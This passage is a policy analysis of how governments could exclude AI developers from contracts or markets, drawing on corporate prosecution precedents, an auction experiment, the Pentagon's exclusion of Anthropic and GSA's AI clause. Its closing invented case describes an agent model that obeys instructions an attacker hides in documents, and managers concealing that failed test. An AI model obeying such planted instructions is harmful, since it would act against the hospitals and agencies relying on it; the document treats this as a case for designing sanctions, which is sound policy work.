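IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* shows that $128 million of the payment was fees KPMG had earned from the scheme. A $456 million penalty would deter a firm expecting the same fees only if it saw at least a 28% chance of being punished. A much lower chance of losing its whole audit business would also deter it, but after 2005 a large auditor had good reason to doubt that prosecutors would risk causing that loss.

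Prosecutors became more lenient towards large companies in general. Caplin & Drysdale's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements* counted 23 such agreements with major US corporations from 2002 to 2005, and no conviction of a major corporation for accounting or securities fraud after Andersen was convicted. Many of those companies presumably had plenty of competitors, so fear of concentration can explain only part of the change. Job losses probably worried prosecutors at least as much.

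### Pfizer's subsidiary

In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over the illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. The total included a criminal fine of $1.195 billion, the largest in US history at the time, according to JURIST's *Pfizer settles health care fraud suit for record $2.3 billion* (2009). The guilty plea came from a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn, rather than from Pfizer itself.

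A conviction would have barred Pfizer from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes for older and poorer people. Prosecutors thought this might close the company, so they accepted a plea from a subsidiary four corporate levels down, as Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* explains. Griffin and Segal (2010), in *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail*, compared this to having an imaginary friend take the blame for a crime. Pfizer paid a heavy fine but could keep selling to the programmes its conduct had harmed.

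Techdirt objected that if Pfizer had closed, other companies would probably have taken over its drugs. That is plausible in the long run, but patients who needed a patented drug might have had to wait while the rights changed hands. Pfizer's agreement with the health department kept exclusion as a possible penalty for a serious breach, according to POGO's *Big Penalties for Big Pharma*. This resembled ZTE's suspended ban, except that officials had just shown they were reluctant to exclude Pfizer.

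Prosecutors did not always have to limit the consequences to a subsidiary. Three years later, the EPA suspended BP's parent company after prosecutors charged one of its subsidiaries. If a rule for AI developers excluded only the legal entity that broke it, a developer could put its riskiest work in a separate company and let that company take the penalty.

### Debarment in a laboratory auction

Cerrone and colleagues tested what buyers pay when offenders leave a small market. Participants at the University of Bonn bid for contracts in groups of four. Two strong bidders had random costs between 20 and 60 points, and two weak bidders had costs between 80 and 120. The lowest bid won, and the buyer paid that amount.

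The two strong bidders could agree to collude before each auction. One would pay the other to stand aside and could then bid much higher, with only the weak bidders to beat. After two practice stages, each group played 16 rounds under one of four rules, with twelve groups per rule. Under three of the rules, an agreement had a 50% chance of being detected. The penalty was exclusion for three rounds, exclusion for six rounds or a fine of 24 points, depending on the rule. Cerrone and colleagues set the fine to match what strong bidders lost, on average, from a three-round exclusion.

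| Result | No sanction | Three-round exclusion | Six-round exclusion | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often strong bidders chose to collude | 92% | 58% | 23% | 48% |
| Rounds in which strong bidders were absent | 0% | 27% | 7% | 0% |
| Average price the buyer paid | 70.7 | 65.0 | 43.7 | 50.9 |

The short exclusion reduced collusion by more than a third, but the buyer's price fell by only 8%, which was not statistically significant. Bidders still colluded often enough that the strong ones missed more than a quarter of the rounds, and the buyer then had to choose between two expensive suppliers. The long exclusion cut the price by 38% because the threat of it deterred bidders, so the buyer rarely had to exclude them.

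Cerrone and colleagues also suggest that weak bidders may have learned to keep their prices high without any agreement. When strong bidders were absent, weak bidders bid an average of 106 under the short exclusion and 92 under the long one. But the 92 average comes from only 13 rounds, which could represent as few as three exclusions. The 106 average is also below the 110 that the experiment's theory predicts for two weak bidders competing honestly. The absence of low-cost competitors could therefore explain the high prices without tacit collusion.

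The experiment suggests that a short exclusion can be a poor compromise for officials worried about concentration, because it may deter too few violations and so remove suppliers more often. The fine produced a lower price than the short exclusion at a similar cost to offenders, and Cerrone and colleagues prefer fines where authorities can use them. However, every detected agreement in the experiment was punished automatically, while real officials may hesitate to impose a long ban. The experiment also had no entry by new suppliers, and an exclusion would do less damage to competition where entry is easy.

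### The Pentagon's suppliers after Anthropic

On 1 May 2026, about two months after excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026).

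The eight suppliers do not all sell the same thing, so their number may overstate how competitive the market is. NVIDIA is best known for chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large cloud services that can host other companies' models. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, singles out OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as the companies bringing top-tier models. If those three are the closest substitutes for Anthropic, the exclusion cut the department's choice of leading developers from four to three.

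The same four developers can sell to private businesses, which remain free to buy from Anthropic. Their shares of either market would matter more than their number, because one developer could make most of the sales. In a hypothetical market with four equal suppliers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,500. If a government bans one supplier from the whole market and the other three divide its customers equally, the index rises to 3,333. That increase of about 833 points is more than twice the increase that followed Andersen's collapse.

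Evans and Schwartz quote the 1997 US merger guidelines, which presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. An official who excludes a developer could therefore increase concentration by an amount that competition authorities would challenge if rivals caused it by buying the developer. An excluded developer may return, though, whereas a merger is normally permanent.

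The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic had a much narrower effect than a market ban would have. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, so it remained a strong competitor for private customers. The Pentagon also gained suppliers in the following months, but it would be wrong to credit the exclusion for this. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department was trying to work with a broader range of AI providers, and several of the new partners already worked with it. The department might have signed many of the same agreements if Anthropic had stayed.

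Competition may have weakened more on contract terms than on price. The eight agreements allow the department to use the technology "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026), and Anthropic had been excluded for resisting a similar clause. Its exclusion gave other developers a reason not to compete by offering stricter safeguards. Having more suppliers does not help a buyer who wants those safeguards if they have all accepted the same permissive terms.

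### Robotaxis after Cruise

California's suspension of Cruise left Waymo without its main rival in San Francisco, but it accounts for only part of Waymo's lead. General Motors kept Cruise open for another year and gave other reasons for closing it. Waymo also had a working product that passengers wanted, and might have taken the lead without the suspension. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have since started robotaxi services, so Cruise's exit did not close the market to newcomers.

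California barred Waymo from freeways despite the company's size, which suggests that officials can act against a dominant company if they don't have to shut it down.

### Smaller rivals

Sparing the largest firms from exclusion can itself concentrate a market. Suppose a safety programme costs every developer $50 million per model. A large developer that officials would never exclude can skip the programme and spend the money on computing power. A small developer that depends on government contracts cannot risk exclusion, so it pays for the programme and falls further behind. A credible threat to exclude the large developer would remove this advantage and protect a rival that had behaved more safely.

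Customers may add to the largest developer's advantage. A hospital choosing between two models has a reason to prefer the one from a developer that regulators would not dare to exclude. That developer would then win business because it was effectively exempt, and would become even harder to exclude as more hospitals came to depend on it.

Evidence from US contracting fits part of this argument. Agencies exclude small firms far more often than large ones. In the study by Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, only smaller defence contractors lost government revenue after fraud cases. Neither finding shows how much business larger competitors gained as a result.

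Excluding a large firm does not always help small ones. The four surviving audit firms absorbed most of Andersen's market share. About 90% of the large companies that GAO surveyed said smaller auditors lacked the capacity to serve them, and more than 70% of midsize and smaller auditors were not seeking such clients. Small auditors did much better with clients they could already handle. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, the share using one of the four largest firms fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006, though the heavier workload under Sarbanes-Oxley may also have led the big firms to drop small clients.

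AI customers would probably divide in a similar way. A small developer could take over a company's customer-service chatbot, but few small developers could quickly replace a frontier model that runs long and difficult tasks. The start-up Reflection is on the Pentagon's list, which is encouraging for small developers, although permission to deploy a model does not guarantee its use.

### Open models and the cost of switching

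Downloadable models limit the harm from excluding a developer, because customers can run them on their own computers or choose between cloud companies that host them. The remaining closed developers then can't raise prices much without losing customers to the free alternative. An open model is hard to recall because people keep their own copies, and those copies remain available when a supplier disappears.

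That protection is weakest for the most demanding users. The best closed models still outperform open ones, and running a large open model takes expensive hardware and skilled staff. Several of the strongest open models, including DeepSeek's, are Chinese, so a US defence agency is unlikely to accept them.

Switching between closed models can be slow too. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that Claude is too deeply embedded in contractors' work to replace like an ordinary application. Contractors have used it to write code, test security and find software flaws, and often cannot tell which parts of a product it helped write. In some cases a replacement would take at least six months, and for some tasks contractors had found no viable substitute. The trade associations had reason to stress the difficulty because they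 were supporting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had largely completed its own move away from Claude by September, which suggests that the department, at least, could move most of its work in about the time TechNet described.

Easier switching helps a regulator because customers suffer less when a developer is excluded, and the developer loses them faster, which strengthens the threat of exclusion. Developers benefit when switching is harder. The Pentagon's instructions for removing Claude allowed temporary exemptions only in rare circumstances, where an office could show that it had no viable alternative. A developer that expects such exemptions has a reason to make its model as hard to replace as possible.

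## How a rule excluding AI developers could be written

The closest thing the United States has to a rule excluding unsafe AI suppliers is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers large language models when they process government data.

### The GSA clause

GSA issued its first draft on 6 March, three days after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), agencies could use a model for "any lawful Government purpose", and the model could not refuse work on the basis of its developer's "discretionary policies". An agency could suspend the model until the contractor fixed "performance issues". If the agency ended the contract because the model breached the "Unbiased AI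 Principles", which included political neutrality, the contractor had to pay the reasonable cost of removing it. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not define "performance issues" or "decommissioning costs".

Critics thought these terms would make AI less safe. The news site MeriTalk quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, who warned that the terms would force vendors to remove safeguards and scare responsible companies away from government work. The objection applies most clearly to safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that blocks questions about making weapons. The draft partly protected refusals a model learned in training, because it did not require developers to retrain their models.

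GSA narrowed the terms in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the second draft limited the licence to the work described in the contract. It also required an agency to give the contractor written notice, explain its reasons and allow a chance to fix the problem before charging for removal.

The final version kept less of the language on neutrality but gave agencies more freedom to suspend models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause caps the removal costs a contractor must pay at 25% of the affected order. Agencies can now suspend a model "at any time", whether or not it has performance issues. The contractor must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. It must report a material violation of the clause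 within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Anex-Ries welcomed the final terms as "a significant improvement". An agency that discovered a hidden safety failure could stop using the model that day. But the developer would lose only that agency's work and could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

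### Proposals to require a safety review

In a letter to President Trump on 11 May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed making federal contracts conditional on a safety evaluation before release. The developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive a "greenlight". The rule would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A new office in the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties and refer wilful violations to prosecutors.

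The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would advise on the evaluations. It already reviews some models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but only under voluntary agreements (Godoy 2026, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). Under the proposal, a developer that failed the review could still release its model if it gave up government work. The think tank Third Way goes further in *Check Before Launch*, arguing that a model that fails a mandatory review should not be released to the public at all.

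In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the government enforce AI standards the way it enforces cybersecurity standards, by requiring suppliers to meet them to win contracts. The government would sort AI systems by risk and reserve costly compliance audits for the riskier ones. Outside auditors would do much of the checking, and officials would give final approval. Contract rules would also require suppliers to report incidents.

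The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March, asked state agencies to recommend changes to the rules on suspending contractors and declaring them ineligible. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026), the changes are meant to keep the state from hiring companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The agencies also had to propose certifications in which AI vendors would describe their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Both sets of recommendations were due in July. Neither measure would clearly cover a developer that hid a failed cybersecurity test, so the order is closer to a civil rights rule than a safety rule.

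California's AI order applies only to state purchasing, but the Bloomberg Government commentary *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that AI vendors cannot do without that market. It also notes that companies have little chance to lobby against a certification before it takes effect. Procurement rules are therefore quick to adopt, but the public has less opportunity to scrutinise them than it would ordinary legislation.

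### Trigger and standard of proof

The trigger for exclusion could be a lie to the regulator, a skipped test, a dangerous model or harm. A lie is relatively easy to prove, as it was in ZTE's case, and so is a skipped test if the law requires developers to keep logs. Harm is the most persuasive ground for exclusion, but a regulator that waits for harm cannot prevent it. A dangerous model calls for quick action even if the developer has behaved honestly, so it is a good reason for suspension but a poor one for debarment.

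Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint for federal law, would penalise developers that knowingly make false statements or fail to keep required records. It would protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and would not penalise any developer solely for a truthful disclosure. The protection should cover only reporting, because otherwise a developer could escape punishment for carelessness by confessing to it.

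California's requirement of a court finding best protects companies from a mistaken exclusion, but it could delay exclusion for years, as the FDA's wait for criminal convictions did. A rule can instead require stronger evidence for longer orders, as US contracting rules do by requiring less proof for a suspension than for a debarment. The August blueprint would let a court uphold an emergency order on "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In US law, this usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which can be less than proof that it is more likely true than not.

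A low standard of proof makes sense for a very short order. Suppose officials stop a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue from operating for 72 hours. The developer loses about $82 million in revenue and, if half of that would have been profit, $41 million in profit. If there is a 10% chance that its model would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage in those three days, the expected damage is $100 million. That is more than the developer loses, so the order is worthwhile even though officials are probably wrong about the danger. A three-year exclusion would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

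### Who decides

A contracting officer can act quickly and knows how the agency uses the model, but may know little about AI safety and may be in a dispute with the supplier over price or terms. A technical body such as CAISI can judge a test better, but Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which is small for checking the work of companies with billions in revenue. A court is the most independent of the three, but judges would need expert help and more time.

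A rule could have CAISI examine the model, an enforcement official bring the case, and a panel from outside the agency decide it, much as the World Bank's outside board decides appeals. Private auditors could help with the examinations, provided that officials keep the final decision, as CSET and Americans for Responsible Innovation recommend.

Emergencies need a faster procedure. Under the August blueprint, only senior officials in offices named by law could stop a model without first going to court. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a judge to extend it.

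New York's attorney general is responsible for enforcing the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring report that on 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a specialist unit for AI safety cases. The unit can build technical knowledge, but the attorney general is an elected politician, so the state would still need safeguards against politically motivated enforcement.

### Target and scope

The most precise rule would exclude only the model or product that caused the problem. This suits a technical fault, since the developer's other products may be safe. It works badly when the developer has lied, because a company that falsified one report may have falsified others. A rule could therefore exclude only the product when it is dangerous, but the whole firm when it has been dishonest.

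An order against a firm should also cover the companies it controls, as the World Bank's debarments normally do. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed counting affiliates together when deciding which developers the rule covers. The group preferred rules for developers over rules for models because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and the computing power available to it.

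The company that sells an AI system to the government may not be the one that built the model. In comments on GSA's June draft, the software company Palantir objected to being responsible for other companies' models, while the chipmaker NVIDIA objected to duties for publishers of open models who might never see government data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Both companies had a commercial interest in avoiding the duties, but a rule should still penalise whoever controlled the failed safeguard. If a developer lied about a test, the reseller should lose the right to supply that model but keep its other contracts.

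Barring a named person, as the FDA does with investigators, makes sense when records show who approved the lie. The August blueprint would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, which would help identify that person. The rule should still let the officer show that someone else altered the report.

A government can exclude a developer from new contracts, all contracts, grants, public research computing, access to chips or the whole market. A contract ban is the easiest to administer, and a market ban protects the most people.

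Public research computing means the supercomputers that governments fund for universities and, in some programmes, start-ups. Losing access would have very little effect on a frontier developer, because it owns or rents far more computing power. A start-up that trains its models on a public machine could lose months of work. The operator could easily enforce a ban because it already approves users and projects. But the ban might also block university researchers who study the developer's models, including those trying to make them safer. The rule could exempt their projects if the developer neither funds nor directs them.

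States and agencies also have to decide whether to recognise one another's exclusions. Cross-debarment makes recognition automatic. California's order instead requires the state's information security chief to review new federal supply chain risk designations, and if one is improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the designated company.

### Length and conditions for return

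A fixed term is simple and predictable, but a developer could wait out the term without changing anything. An order that ends once the developer fixes the problem does little to deter violations. The World Bank's combination of a minimum term and conditional release avoids both problems, though someone must check that the firm has met the conditions.

AI models also go out of date quickly. A six-month ban on one model may have little effect on the developer if it planned to replace the model after three. The order should therefore cover successors until they pass the test the original failed. A three-year ban on a whole firm may span several generations of models, so near its end officials may be excluding products that nobody had designed at the time of the offence.

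If a developer is excluded for hiding a test result, reasonable conditions for its return would be an independent retest, complete logs and a new officer in charge of safety reports. The retest should include questions the developer has not seen, since a developer that knew all the questions could train the model to pass. An outside monitor could then compare later reports with the logs.

An exclusion can be hard to contest when the test behind it is secret. GSA's March draft let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep the questions and methods secret. The June draft also required the government to give the contractor enough information to understand a finding of non-compliance. A rule for developers could keep the questions secret before the test, show them to the developer after a failure, and use new ones for the next attempt. Where a question would reveal how to make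 a weapon, a security-cleared expert could review it on the developer's behalf.

### Essential services, transition and appeal

Some users cannot safely stop using a model on the day its developer is excluded. US contracting rules allow exceptions for compelling reasons, while the World Bank's rules do not. Allowing no exceptions discourages developers from making themselves irreplaceable, but it might delay treatment at a hospital that relies on an excluded developer's model.

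The rule could exempt the user instead of the developer. A hospital, for example, would have to show that it had no safe alternative, publish its reasons and set a date for switching. The developer would supply the model at cost during the exemption, so it would not profit from being hard to replace.

The deadline to stop using an excluded developer's model could depend on the danger. If the model might leak patient records, a hospital needs to disconnect it immediately and use a manual backup. If the developer lied about a risk that does not affect hospitals, the hospital could reasonably take several months to phase the model out. Preparing before any violation also makes it easier to switch suppliers. GSA's March draft, for example, required contractors to provide tools for exporting government data in open formats. The rule must also specify who pays for the switch. Under GSA's 25% cap,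 the agency pays the rest, but making the developer pay everything could deter small companies from government work.

A rule can suspend an order on appeal until a judge rules, or leave it in force. Suspension protects an innocent developer from losses it may never recover, but gives a guilty one a reason to delay, as happened in the FDA's contested cases. Under the August blueprint, an emergency order stays in force while a court decides quickly, but lapses if the court has not ruled within a fixed period. Either side can then appeal in the normal way. For ordinary debarments, a right to notice and a prior hearing would make the rule easier to defend in court, since Judge Lin ruled against the government partly because Anthropic had received neither.

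### Safeguards against political use

A published list of violations limits what officials can punish. "Submitted a false evaluation report" is a usable entry because developers can tell in advance what would violate it. GSA's final clause is vaguer, letting the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. She worried that officials might use it to reject companies whose content they disliked. Anex-Ries also thought the clause left an official "a little bit of room" to pressure a vendor, though less than the drafts had.

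Secret criteria are even harder to challenge. The August blueprint alleged that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups called in a joint letter for the White House to publish its AI framework, arguing that a lack of accountability would damage public trust. The list of violations and the range of penalties can be published even though some details of dangerous tests need to stay secret.

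Advance notice lets the developer correct a factual mistake and creates a record that a court can compare with the final decision. When the danger is too urgent for that, the official can give reasons with the order and hold the hearing within days.

An independent decision-maker needs protection from dismissal over an unpopular ruling, and should have no other business with the company. The May letter proposed that reviewers from a government body step aside while that body is in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer. Under such a rule, Emil Michael could not have assessed the risk from Anthropic while he was negotiating its contract.

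The same letter proposed audits by GAO and a public catalogue of evaluation methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous material. A useful addition would be a list of cases in which officials found a violation but chose not to exclude the developer. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether an excluded company did anything worse than its competitors.

California's review of federal designations is another kind of check, but the official who conducts it works for a governor with his own political aims. The Governor of California's announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), presents the order as a response to the president. The state and federal governments may each end up protecting companies that the other dislikes.

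### An invented case of a hidden test

Suppose a developer tests a new model that can work as an agent. In one attempt out of five, the model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The developer's safety framework requires a fix before release, and the fix would take three months. Managers instead remove the result from the report to the regulator and release the model on time, gaining $300 million in profit.

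Eight months later, private hospitals use the model to summarise patient records and, as an agent, to book appointments. A federal agency uses it as an agent to process benefit claims. An employee then sends the regulator the original test log.

Under a rule built from the options above, a senior official orders the developer to switch off the agent functions for 72 hours. A judge extends the order based on the log and a repeat of the test. The developer has 30 days to answer the charge of filing a false report, and an outside panel then chooses the sanction.

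The developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, including $2 billion from agent functions and $200 million from federal contracts. Half of any lost revenue would have been profit. The developer had a 25% chance of being caught and sanctioned, so a sanction would have had to cost it more than $1.2 billion to deter the lie. The table compares four decisions the panel could make, assuming the emergency order ends when the panel decides.

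| Decision | Cost to the developer | Expected cost at 25% | Hospitals | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of revenue | $300 million | $75 million | Agent functions return, with the fault | Agent functions return, with the fault |
| Suspended six-month market ban, with repairs and a monitor | $50 million, plus $2.5 billion if it breaks the terms | $12.5 million, if it keeps the terms | Agent functions return after the repair | Agent functions return after the repair |
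| Six-month limit on agent functions | $500 million | $125 million | Keep the summaries; staff book appointments | Staff or another supplier process claims |
| Three-year debarment from federal contracts | $300 million | $75 million | Agent functions return, with the fault | Has six months to find another supplier |

The fine and the debarment cost the developer the same amount, and neither removes the danger from the hospitals. The debarment also forces the agency to replace the whole model, which could delay benefit payments. Debarment would make sense only if the agency could no longer trust anything the developer told it.

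The limit on agent functions deals with most of the danger and costs the developer more. Hospitals would still need a warning, because a hidden instruction could also distort a summary that a doctor relies on. The limit alone would deter the lie only if it lasted more than 14 months.

A suspended ban, like the one in ZTE's first settlement, does almost nothing to deter the first lie but could deter a second. Suppose a second lie would gain the developer $300 million, a ban would cost it $2.5 billion, and the monitor gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching the lie. If the developer is certain that officials would impose the ban, the expected cost of lying is $1.5 billion. If it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that they would close its business, the expected cost falls to $300 million, no more than the gain.

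Combining the fine with the six-month limit would cost the developer $800 million, for an expected cost of $200 million. Adding the debarment would raise the expected cost to $275 million, still less than the gain. Increasing the chance of detection would work better. If whistleblower protection and mandatory log-keeping raised it to 40%, the fine and the limit together would have an expected cost of $320 million, enough to deter the lie without debarring the firm. The panel could also bar the manager who removed the result from signing safety reports, which would not burden the hospitals or the agency.
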